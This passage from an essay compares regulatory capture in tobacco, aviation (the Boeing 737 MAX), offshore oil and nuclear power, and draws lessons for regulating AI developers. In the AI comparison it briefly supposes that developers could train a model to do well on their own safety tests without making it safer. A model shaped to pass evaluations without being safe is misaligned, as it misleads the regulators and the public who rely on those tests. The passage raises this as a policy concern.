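In *Norms, rules and policy tools*, Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues (2022) looked at why the rules so rarely spread beyond health ministries. They interviewed 115 officials, campaigners and researchers in Ethiopia, India and Uganda, three countries with a comparatively good record. They treated Article 5.3 as a policy instrument with three parts: norms about how officials should regard the industry, rules about what officials may do, and practical tools for following the rules.

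Officials in trade, customs and finance mostly accepted that tobacco companies' interests conflict with public health, but did not conclude that they should avoid the companies. A Ugandan trade official acknowledged the conflict but said "you have to support the economy", and an Ethiopian customs official argued that talking to someone is not interference. One official in the Indian state of Karnataka remembered getting a notice about not dealing with the industry but had forgotten the details.

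The tools were the weakest part. Ugandan law forbids officials from interacting with the industry unless it is strictly necessary, but the government had not issued guidance on when interaction is necessary. India's code of conduct mostly repeated the wording of the international guidelines. An official who gets a meeting request from a cigarette company would still have to decide alone whether to accept.

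The Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which campaign groups compile, has the most recent figures. Groups in each country use public information to answer 20 questions based on the guidelines (Global Tobacco Index, 2025). Countries can score from 0 to 100, and a lower score means less interference. The 2025 edition covers 100 countries and the two years to March 2025. Of the 90 countries assessed before, 46 had worse scores and 34 had better ones, according to STOP's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025). Brunei had the best score, at 14. The United States, which has never ratified the treaty, scored 94.

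New Zealand fell from 2nd place in 2023 to 53rd in the *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, in which Assunta and Dela Rosa attribute the drop to a new government that reversed strong tobacco laws. The treaty bound New Zealand throughout, so its protection evidently depends a good deal on who is in office. The explanation also points to a problem with the index. It is supposed to measure industry interference, not health or the quality of the law, but a campaign group may be more inclined to see interference when a government has just repealed a law the group admired.

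### Stronger laws and less smoking?

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used the index to test whether countries that keep the industry out do better, in *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, which they describe as the first study to do so. They compared the 2019 index for 30 countries with smoking rates and with WHO's ratings of each country's policies under MPOWER, its package of recommended tobacco policies.

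An interference score ten points higher was associated with a policy rating about 0.9 points lower, on a scale from 6 to 29 that excluded taxes, and with 1.7 percentage points more adults smoking daily. Among individual policies, the clearest link was with bans on advertising and sponsorship. The researchers found no significant link with smoke-free public places or tobacco taxes.

This is weak support for the firewall. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues give a smaller, statistically insignificant estimate of the link with policy. When they repeated the analysis with 72 countries, the link with policy remained, but the link with smoking was no longer significant. They also compared interference in 2017 and 2018 with smoking in 2019, which left little time for policy changes to affect smoking.

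Even a solid correlation would be hard to interpret. A government determined to reduce smoking will probably both pass strong laws and keep cigarette companies out of policy-making, so the two would go together even if excluding the companies achieved nothing. Brunei has the least interference of any country in the index, yet its rate of tobacco use fell only from 16.7% in 2000 to 16.2% in 2020. Following countries before and after they adopted a strict firewall would be more informative, and in 2017 Fooks and colleagues called for research on the effects of strong implementation. For now, the evidence that the industry did harm when it took part in policy-making is much better than the evidence that Article 5.3 has undone that harm.

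### The cigarette test

Some of the best evidence of harm concerns a technical standard. To measure tar and nicotine, a laboratory puts a cigarette in a machine that takes puffs of a fixed size and traps the smoke. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, specifies a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, taken once a minute. European Union law limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide levels as measured by this method.

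The US Federal Trade Commission, a government agency, specified the first machine testing standard for cigarettes in 1966, before the tobacco industry had one. Baker (2014) points this out in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, a reply to the industry's critics written in 2001 for a tobacco research journal. CORESTA, a research organisation dominated by tobacco companies, published a similar method in 1969. National versions differed slightly until ISO adopted a common standard in 1991, after CORESTA had run comparisons between laboratories.

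The industry did dominate that later stage. In a 1993 letter that came out through American lawsuits, a Philip Morris employee estimated that the industry made up about 80% of ISO's tobacco committee. He thought it best to do all the technical work within CORESTA and then have ISO endorse it. Of the 52 people at the committee's 1995 meeting, only seven, apart from the two running its secretariat, said they represented a national standards body.

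Small choices in the method mattered a lot to the companies. In another document from 1993, a Philip Morris manager described preparing for a European tar limit of 15 milligrams. The Marlboro sold in Europe had measured about 15.5 milligrams, but measured about 14.5 under the new common method, and he noted that the cigarette had not changed. Baker says that the national methods differed by only about 10% and that harmonising them was ordinary science. Both accounts could be right, since a one-milligram shift is well within 10% and was enough to bring the cigarette under the limit.

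The larger flaw comes from tiny holes that manufacturers put in filters. In the machine, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover some of the holes with their lips and fingers, and draw harder to get the nicotine they need. A cigarette can therefore give a person a much higher dose than the machine measures.

The companies understood this and argued about it. In the 1980s British American Tobacco sold a cigarette called Barclay as having one milligram of tar, although it measured five when the air channels in its filter were blocked. Philip Morris objected that the test did not suit this design. British American Tobacco replied that all ventilated cigarettes gave smokers more than the machine recorded. Unlike in the worked example, there was a rival to contradict the company's advice. But the dispute ended in 1989 with a private agreement that CORESTA would develop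 a new test for Barclay's type of filter, leaving the measurements of conventional cigarettes unchanged.

Baker accepts that machine readings do not predict what smokers take in, and says that nobody meant them to. He adds that public health scientists had themselves been calling for low-tar cigarettes since the 1950s. Governments share the blame for basing health limits on a test designed only to rank products. But WHO (2020) says in an information sheet on tobacco testing that companies promoted "light" and "mild" cigarettes as an alternative to quitting, knowing that the readings were misleading.

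In 2005 WHO set up its own Tobacco Laboratory Network (TobLabNet), made up of government, university and other laboratories independent of the industry. WHO says it did so because of the industry's influence on ISO's committees. No industry representative attends the network's meetings or helps to develop or validate its methods. The network has validated a more intense test, with 55-millilitre puffs every 30 seconds and the filter holes blocked.

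The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, used the WHO Intense method to test the filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands. Its *Comparison between WHO Intense method and ISO method* (2023) reports tar readings 1.7 to 17 times higher than under the ISO method, and nicotine readings 1.2 to 11 times higher. The gap was widest for the brands with the lowest ISO readings. Under the WHO method, every brand exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide, according to RIVM's *Smokers inhale more tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide when measured with WHO* method. Legislators had chosen those limits with the gentler ISO test in mind, so the results do not show that the companies broke the law.

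The new test, though independent, does not measure health risk either. WHO warns that no machine can reproduce how all people smoke, and that it would be a misuse of machine readings to compare the risks of different brands. Some of the network's methods draw on ISO's. ISO has since published its own intense method, which fully blocks the ventilation holes. *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products* cites the 2018 version.

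European law still relies on the older ISO test. When the EU prepared new limits in 2000, it defended the ISO method as the only international standard. In 2018 a Dutch anti-smoking foundation and 14 other organisations began trying to get cigarettes that failed the intense test taken off the market. In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that the ISO method was valid and bound manufacturers, but that it did not bind the general public because the EU had never published it in its official journal.

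A Rotterdam court then found no guarantee that Dutch filter cigarettes met the limits and said the European Commission had to come up with a suitable test, DutchNews reported in *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022). The EU court ruled again in April 2026, holding that the ISO standards remain the mandatory reference as long as they are accessible, so authorities cannot use another method to withdraw cigarettes from sale, according to Eunews (2026). The campaign site TabakNee reports in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* that the Dutch health ministry agrees in principle that the method is inadequate. Campaigners hope to change it when the EU revises its tobacco law. The test that the industry helped to write still determines which cigarettes are legal in Europe, 21 years after WHO set up its independent network.

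### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Birhane and colleagues are among those who want AI policy to borrow from tobacco control. The main obstacle is that the first principle of the guidelines, that the industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health, fits AI less well. An Ethiopian official told Ralston and colleagues that public health policy aims to reduce the number of tobacco users to zero, while the industry wants to maximise its business. *WHO FCTC* (2020) quotes a British judge who wrote in 2016 that the industry "facilitates and furthers, quite deliberately, a health epidemic". Few governments want to reduce the number of AI users to zero. AI already has large benefits, and a developer that wants people to trust its models has some of the same reasons as the public to avoid a disaster. Some developers have asked for regulation, and Anthropic has insisted on limits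 that the US defence department did not want.

AI may have more in common with food than with tobacco, since the food industry sells both useful and harmful products. Ralston and colleagues note that there is no clear consensus on whether the food industry and public health conflict. WHO has therefore drafted a six-step procedure for officials to judge conflicts of interest in nutrition programmes. Medicines regulators also hear from experts with company ties but limit their voting.

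Tobacco regulators also need to know less than AI regulators about what companies are doing. They can tax cigarettes, ban advertising and make restaurants smoke-free without knowing any trade secrets, and any laboratory can buy a packet of cigarettes to test. To find out whether an unreleased AI model is dangerous, a regulator needs access that only the developer can give. The risks also change from one model to the next, so a list of required disclosures could soon leave out the most important one. In terms of the worked example, the tobacco industry's interests diverge very widely from the regulator's, and the regulator already knows roughly what to do. That makes tobacco the easiest case for excluding industry, so success there would be weak evidence that exclusion would work for AI.

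In some respects, AI companies differ less from tobacco companies than they appear to. Tobacco companies also asked for rules, provided that they could write them. The guidelines judge a voluntary code by whether companies offer it as a substitute for enforceable law, and officials can apply that test to any industry without first judging its morals. The voluntary pledge that Khanna criticised would fail if the government adopted it in place of legislation. Anthropic's bill would pass this test because it would create binding law, but it would conflict with the separate rule against industry drafts.

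There is also no archive of AI companies' internal papers like the one that lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to release. Without such evidence, there is good reason not to accuse developers of a similar conspiracy, but its absence does not justify assuming good faith, since an official dealing with cigarette companies in 1978 had not seen their internal papers either.

The history of the cigarette test applies to AI better than the rest of the tobacco story because it doesn't depend on the product being lethal. Manufacturers knew how the test machine worked and designed filters that did well on it. Lawmakers then wrote the test into law because no other was available. AI developers also devise many of the tests for their own models, and could train a model to do well on a test without making the model any safer. If a legislature adopts those tests because it has nothing better, they may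 be as hard to replace as the ISO method has been for the EU.

A firewall around testing methods would be much narrower than Article 5.3. Developers could still meet officials, comment on bills and explain their models, but independent scientists, perhaps at the government AI safety institutes, would choose and validate the tests. WHO suggests that regulators charge tobacco manufacturers for independent testing, and AI regulators could charge developers in the same way. They would also need a legal right of access to the models, a problem TobLabNet never faced.

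A broader firewall would have to cover more than the safety regulator. Cigarette companies that could not get access to health ministries lobbied finance and trade officials, who had other priorities. AI developers could lobby more parts of government, including defence and industry ministries that want to buy their products or attract their investment.

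## Aircraft: a regulator that lets the manufacturer certify its own work

WHO set up its laboratory network to keep cigarette makers out of cigarette testing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, instead lets manufacturers' own employees check aircraft against its rules and approve them on its behalf, an arrangement known as delegated certification. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

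Flying became much safer while the FAA let manufacturers certify their own work, but the agency also certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way. Two of those planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is more technical. It came from 28 specialists at the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, led by a former head of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

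### How a Boeing employee comes to act for the government

Federal law requires the FAA to certify every American aircraft design before airlines can use it. The law also lets the agency delegate inspections, tests and findings to qualified outsiders, so that a limited staff can cover a large industry. The FAA has delegated this work for more than 50 years. Manufacturers' engineers know their products in more detail than officials do, and most of the world's aviation authorities delegate for the same reason.

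The current version, the Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005. Under it, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees to do the certifying. The company pays these employees, but they represent the FAA when they judge whether a design complies. Boeing called them authorized representatives during the MAX project. In 2011, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the new system had greatly reduced the FAA's influence over who did this work. Boeing largely chose the employees who checked its designs, much as AI companies can now choose their own auditors.

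The company must first use tests or analysis to show that a design meets a particular standard. If the FAA has delegated that item, a representative decides whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA then reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and issues the certificate. The FAA should delegate only well-understood or low-risk items and keep safety-critical and novel designs for itself.

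Boeing also had a part in the rules on delegation. In 2012, Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process. The agency set up a committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation programme. The FAA's response to the committee's recommendations included expanding delegation.

On the MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the starting share higher, at about 40% of the certification plans, but also found that the FAA delegated more as the project went on. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

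### A single sensor

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus. It put larger engines on the 737, a design the FAA first certified in 1967. In some conditions, their size and position tended to push the nose up. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS tracked the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle became too steep, the software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS read only one. If that sensor failed, the software could force down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

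Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but in test flights the MAX also handled badly when it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a version of MCAS that could move the stabilizer further at low speed. The leader of the technical review says this changed MCAS from a "relatively benign" system to a much more aggressive one. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if something failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told House staff that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

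Boeing relied on pilots to deal with any malfunction and assumed they would respond correctly within four seconds, during which the stabilizer would move a little over one degree. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test flights, in which pilots know what is about to go wrong. The technical review found no studies that supported the figure and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the problem.

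In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had also set off MCAS on the same aircraft a day earlier, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it. In March 2019, another false reading caused MCAS to activate four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157.

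Indonesian investigators also found faults outside Boeing. A mechanic had supplied photographs as proof of work on the Lion Air sensor, but they showed a different aircraft. Still, one bad sensor could not have triggered MCAS if Boeing had designed it to compare two. In its review of the redesigned MAX, the FAA (2022) lists the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue, followed by MCAS's repeated commands and its power over the stabilizer.

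### What the FAA knew

In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe the MCAS software as an addition to an existing system. They wrote in their minutes that if they emphasised it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative, who was supposed to act for the FAA, agreed with the plan. Because the FAA was supposed to review novel designs itself, this label could affect whether the FAA or Boeing checked the software.

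Boeing had a lot of money at stake in that label. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the discounts could have totaled nearly $400 million.

Within hours of approving the stronger MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of the software from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. House staff could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

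Some FAA staff knew about MCAS. According to the technical review, the information was spread across many documents and reached groups that were not in touch with each other, so the danger was hard to see. Boeing did not update its preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS at low speed. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The agency had originally kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated them to Boeing.

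The reviewers believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This is an expert judgement made with hindsight, but it is the best available evidence of what a firewall around checking would have achieved. Such a firewall would have helped with some of the failures more than others.

### Which failures would a firewall have prevented?

Boeing recorded the test pilot's slow reaction in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew of it, and House staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents. Boeing also knew from August 2017 that the alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. An authorized representative agreed to a plan to postpone the fix until 2020, and Boeing had delivered about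 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the first crash.

A firewall would not have fixed this by itself. If government engineers had done all the certifying, Boeing would still have had no duty to report its simulator result. An FAA engineer might have asked for such tests, but only after realising that the software mattered. A legal duty to disclose the result would have worked whether or not Boeing certified its own aircraft.

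The FAA's lack of expertise would also have remained, and might have become a bigger problem at first. The technical review found that some engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had limited experience with key parts of the MAX. A ban on delegation would have given the same 24 engineers far more to do. But the reviewers thought the engineers might have lacked technical insight because they were so little involved in the work. Like the regulator in the worked example that defers for ten years, the FAA may have become less able to judge for itself by relying on Boeing. A firewall could reverse this over time, if Congress paid for the staff.

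The FAA was also easy to persuade on matters it decided itself. Newer aircraft have a system that helps pilots prioritise several warnings at once. The FAA excused the MAX from the requirement to have one after Boeing argued that adding it would be impractical and expensive. In internal slides, Boeing discussed how to structure its "cost story" and said it needed its authorized representatives to support the request. Some experts think such a warning system could have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

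Pressure on the representatives is the failure that a firewall would have addressed most directly. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. The survey measured what people felt, not how often a manager changed a decision, but the system depended on the representatives' independence. Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle any question or difficulty within the company's own unit before involving the FAA.

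Representatives had noticed the faults that later proved fatal. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about repeated activation. Boeing did not resolve either problem, and the FAA did not hear about the 2016 concerns. The representatives had no safe and direct way to take their concerns to the government. An FAA engineer with the same doubts could have refused approval without worrying about a Boeing manager. But an outsider who knew the aircraft less well might not have had those doubts.

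Government employees still face some pressure. The House committee describes FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56% of staff in the certification service said outside influence on the agency was too great and was affecting safety.

The House report calls the FAA's conduct regulatory capture. The case fits Wei and colleagues' strict definition more closely than most of the AI examples. The outcome was clearly against the public interest, and internal documents show how Boeing helped bring it about. But the FAA's own outdated guidance on pilots' reaction times was also part of the cause.

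### The case for delegation

In the 20 years before the Lion Air crash, deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation fell by 95%, according to the FAA. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. The leader of the technical review said the certification process had played a major role in producing safe airliners.

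Delegation may not have caused this improvement. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also affect safety, and the American figures leave out the two MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines. But this record is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company can never be trusted to check its own work.

Aircraft makers also have stronger reasons to be careful than banks did when they estimated their own risks. A crash is public, and investigators can usually trace its cause. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after its second crash, and it was still grounded 18 months later. A bank that understates its risks may look sound for years. Harm from an AI model could be as visible as a crash, but if thousands of people use the model for fraud, it may be impossible to trace each case to a decision by the developer.

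Replacing the manufacturers' engineers would also be difficult. To match the size of Boeing's certification unit, the FAA's oversight office would have had to grow more than thirtyfold, and many of the people with suitable experience already worked for Boeing. FAA staff unions said that even under delegation, the agency had too few inspectors and engineers to supervise the companies' representatives.

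The technical review took no position on whether delegation was desirable in general, but said that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator is sufficiently involved. Its members recommended that the FAA take a more direct role in safety-critical areas, check that it had enough engineers, and let representatives speak to its staff without fear of reprisal. That would amount to a firewall around a small part of the work, with company employees still doing most of the rest.

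### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress largely followed this approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. The law kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA must now check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. The law also let the agency approve or reject the people large manufacturers choose as representatives, and made it illegal for company managers to interfere with their work.

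The FAA's approval of the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, partly shows how this works in practice. The FAA (2026) certified it in August 2026 after "almost a decade of extensive review". The agency said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots interact with the aircraft. It also required changes to the flight-control software and the warning system to meet the new law and accident investigators' recommendations.

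The original MAX took less than five years from application to approval. Closer checking doesn't account for all of the MAX-7's extra time, because the plane also needed a redesigned system to keep ice off its engines. But a similar delay would be a much bigger problem in AI, where a model can be out of date within a year.

### The door plug

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

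The FAA, not Boeing, had issued that aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which confirms that a newly built aircraft is safe to operate. The agency had taken over issuing these certificates for every MAX after the second MAX crash in 2019. Boeing was therefore already firewalled from this final check, but the FAA did not catch the missing bolts. The cabin wall hides many parts from anyone inspecting a finished aircraft, so the mistake would have been easier to catch on the production line.

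A month later, an expert panel that Congress had created in the 2020 law reported on Boeing's safety culture and found a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company. Boeing had reorganised its certification unit to make it harder for managers to retaliate against representatives, but the panel thought they could still do so through pay and furlough decisions. When the FAA renewed Boeing's authority in 2022, it had already required that representatives be free from interference by management, and it had granted three years instead of the five Boeing wanted (Aviacionaldia, 2025).

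The FAA responded to the accident by limiting production of the MAX to 38 a month. It has since raised the limit in stages to 47, Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. The FAA also renewed Boeing's delegated authority for another three years from June 2025, after seeing improvement in most of the areas it reviewed, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements*.

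In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that it and Boeing had found similar production quality, and from 20 July it let Boeing issue the certificates for all new aircraft of both types.

Having Boeing and the regulator take turns was a sensible way to test whether a company is more lenient with itself than a regulator would be. The result is encouraging, though the announcement gave no figures and Boeing knew it had to do well to get its authority back. Banks' risk estimates became less reliable when they were short of capital, and a few months of close attention cannot show what Boeing would do if it were badly behind on deliveries.

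The FAA says it returned the work so that its inspectors can spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. After the missing bolts, that may well be a better use of their time. By late 2026, Boeing is again certifying that its new MAX and 787 aircraft are fit to fly, while the FAA is doing more of the work of approving new designs.

AI developers have little need for the first kind of certificate, because every copy of a model is identical and there are no assembly errors, such as missing bolts, to check for. A model's safety depends on the equivalent of design approval, where the FAA's heavy reliance on Boeing did the most damage.

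## Offshore oil and nuclear power: two safety bodies run by their industries

Boeing's employees certified the 737 MAX against rules that the FAA had issued. Offshore oil companies had more influence, because their trade association wrote many of the technical rules that the federal regulator enforced. American nuclear utilities also set their own safety standards, through a body they founded in 1979, and this seems to have worked much better. Both industries can cause rare but very damaging accidents, and both employ most of the people who understand their technology. The reasons for the difference are therefore relevant to the standards body that AI developers are discussing.

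### An oil lobby that wrote drilling rules

The American Petroleum Institute (API) lobbies for the U.S. oil and gas industry, and its technical experts write safety standards that companies around the world use. Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling. It often adopted API's standards by reference, meaning that a federal regulation cited an API document and required companies to follow it. By 2010 the offshore regulations included nearly 100 API standards, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *U.S. Agency Lets Oil Industry Write Offshore Drilling Rules*.

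On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. Two weeks later, the Minerals Management Service finalised a rule on controlling pressure in deepwater wells, using the American Petroleum Institute's wording. The rule had received two favourable public comments, one from an industry group and the other from BP, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *How Oil Regulator's Partnership With Industry Led To Failure*.

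President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate. In *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its 2011 report, the commission concluded that API's role as the industry's main lobbyist compromised its ability to set reliable standards for drilling safety. Safer operations can cost more, and API regularly opposed rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer. People in the industry told the commission that API's standards had suffered. One said they increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet, instead of the industry's best practice. API also sets its standards by consensus, so the least careful companies have a say in how strict they are.

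That testimony comes from insiders and doesn't compare API's standards with better ones, but the federal rules did have serious gaps. Cement seals a well so that oil and gas cannot escape around the pipe. The cement that BP's contractor Halliburton prepared for Macondo had repeatedly failed Halliburton's own laboratory tests, and its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without first getting a good result. Federal regulations had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and they did not cover the negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to check that nothing leaks in. Requiring the cement to pass a test might not have prevented the blowout, but it would have given the regulator grounds to stop the job.

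API's influence is easier to trace in a rule that it opposed. In the early 2000s, the agency began trying to require every offshore company to show that it had a complete system for managing safety risks. Britain had introduced a similar requirement after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 people. API resisted for years, preferring voluntary practices, and the United States did not adopt the requirement until September 2010.

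API disputed this account of its motives. In *Straight Talk about Safety Rules*, posted on API's website a week after the blowout, Van Ryan (2010) wrote that API supported effective safety management but feared that the proposed regulation would hinder it. The regulation API opposed would make parts of its own published standard compulsory.

Industry objections also limited what the regulator knew. The Oil Spill Commission wrote in its recommendations that the agency dropped a plan to collect more accident data after companies complained about the cost and the White House budget office agreed with them. Companies had no legal duty to report near misses. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unrecorded.

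From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as in European waters, though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission took this as evidence that regulation and safety culture matter more than the inherent danger of the work. But API's standards were only one of many differences between the two regions, so the gap does not measure the harm from letting a lobbying group write rules.

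The regulator was poorly placed to write better rules itself. Its budget stayed flat or fell over two decades while deepwater production boomed. It also leased out the seabed and collected the revenue, which gave it a reason to approve drilling quickly. The commission doubted that government experts could ever match the industry's, partly because the industry pays more. It proposed a separate safety agency, funded by fees on drilling companies, that would develop its standards in consultation with regulators from other oil-producing countries. A firewall would still allow that consultation, since foreign officials can know the technology without working for the companies.

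### Where the industry put its new safety body

The commission also wanted oil companies to create a safety institute that would audit its members and share what it learned. It insisted that the institute be separate from API or any other trade association, because the public would not trust a safety body controlled by a lobbying group. API's reply to the report was hostile. In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements* (Van Ryan, 2011), an API director accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident".

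Two months later, API's board endorsed plans for a Center for Offshore Safety in Houston. Any company exploring or producing in deep water could join, and independent auditors would check members' safety systems, as Snow reported in *API board approve industry offshore safety center*. API's standards and certification arm would run the center with separate funding, according to Fox News' *API to establish offshore safety center in Houston*. API also chose the center's chairman, Insurance Journal (2012) reported. The industry therefore followed the commission's advice to create a safety body but not its advice to keep that body separate from API.

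In March 2012, an industry chief executive, Chad Deaton, complained that the Center had "lost its teeth". A member of its governing board answered that the Center had deliberately kept quiet while it developed its auditing system, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *COS names Williams as executive director*. A year later, the former members of the commission said that the Center was still too closely aligned with API, as Taylor (2013) reported in *Former spill commissioners have 'major concern' with Congress' inaction*. But that June one of them, Boesch (2013), told Congress that the industry had implemented one of the commission's major recommendations by establishing the Center. Both statements can be true, and neither is about whether the Center made drilling safer.

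The government also kept adopting API's documents. When the Interior Department relaxed its drilling rules in 2019, it added an API document that was not in the draft it had published for comment. The document would let companies keep drilling in some situations where they would otherwise have to stop, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *POGO Submits Comment to DOI on Offshore Safety Standards*.

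### How nuclear utilities inspect one another

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards, and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry funds to set and enforce standards for its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents, all from member utilities. A rule barring industry staff from such bodies would have made INPO impossible.

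*Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO worked in 2011, when the United States had 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying site data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing their report. They observed how people worked, including in simulator exercises, and avoided checklists because INPO wanted plants to do better than the law required.

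INPO then gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade to the others right away. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO announced only the plants with a 1.

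The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insured their plants against damage, charged top-rated sites less. It required each utility to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever left. INPO had a budget of about $100 million a year and matched industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise that affected the oil regulator.

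INPO has no legal powers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners or order plants to close. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which arranged more inspections and wrote letters about its concerns. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

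The oil spill commission describes this as the episode that established INPO's authority. It also shows how much INPO depended on the regulator, because INPO's private criticism had not led to the plant's problems being fixed before the NRC closed it.

### How much credit INPO deserves

According to the oil spill commission, the nuclear industry had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns by 2011 and had cut "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level. INPO already existed in the 1980s, so these figures don't compare the industry with and without it.

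Figures from the 1970s would not isolate INPO's effect either, because every utility with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC was changing its own methods at the same time. In the mid-1980s, after equipment failures at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC dropped one type of inspection, which focused on management, and began detailed examinations of safety equipment instead. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear* (2020), the industry's own account of the improvement since 2000, credits the utilities' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and a new regulatory focus on the largest risks, without separating their effects.

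The oil spill commission's praise for INPO also deserves some skepticism. In the same chapter, less than eight years before the first 737 MAX crash, the commission called the FAA's use of manufacturers' employees, including Boeing's, a good example of government and industry sharing experts.

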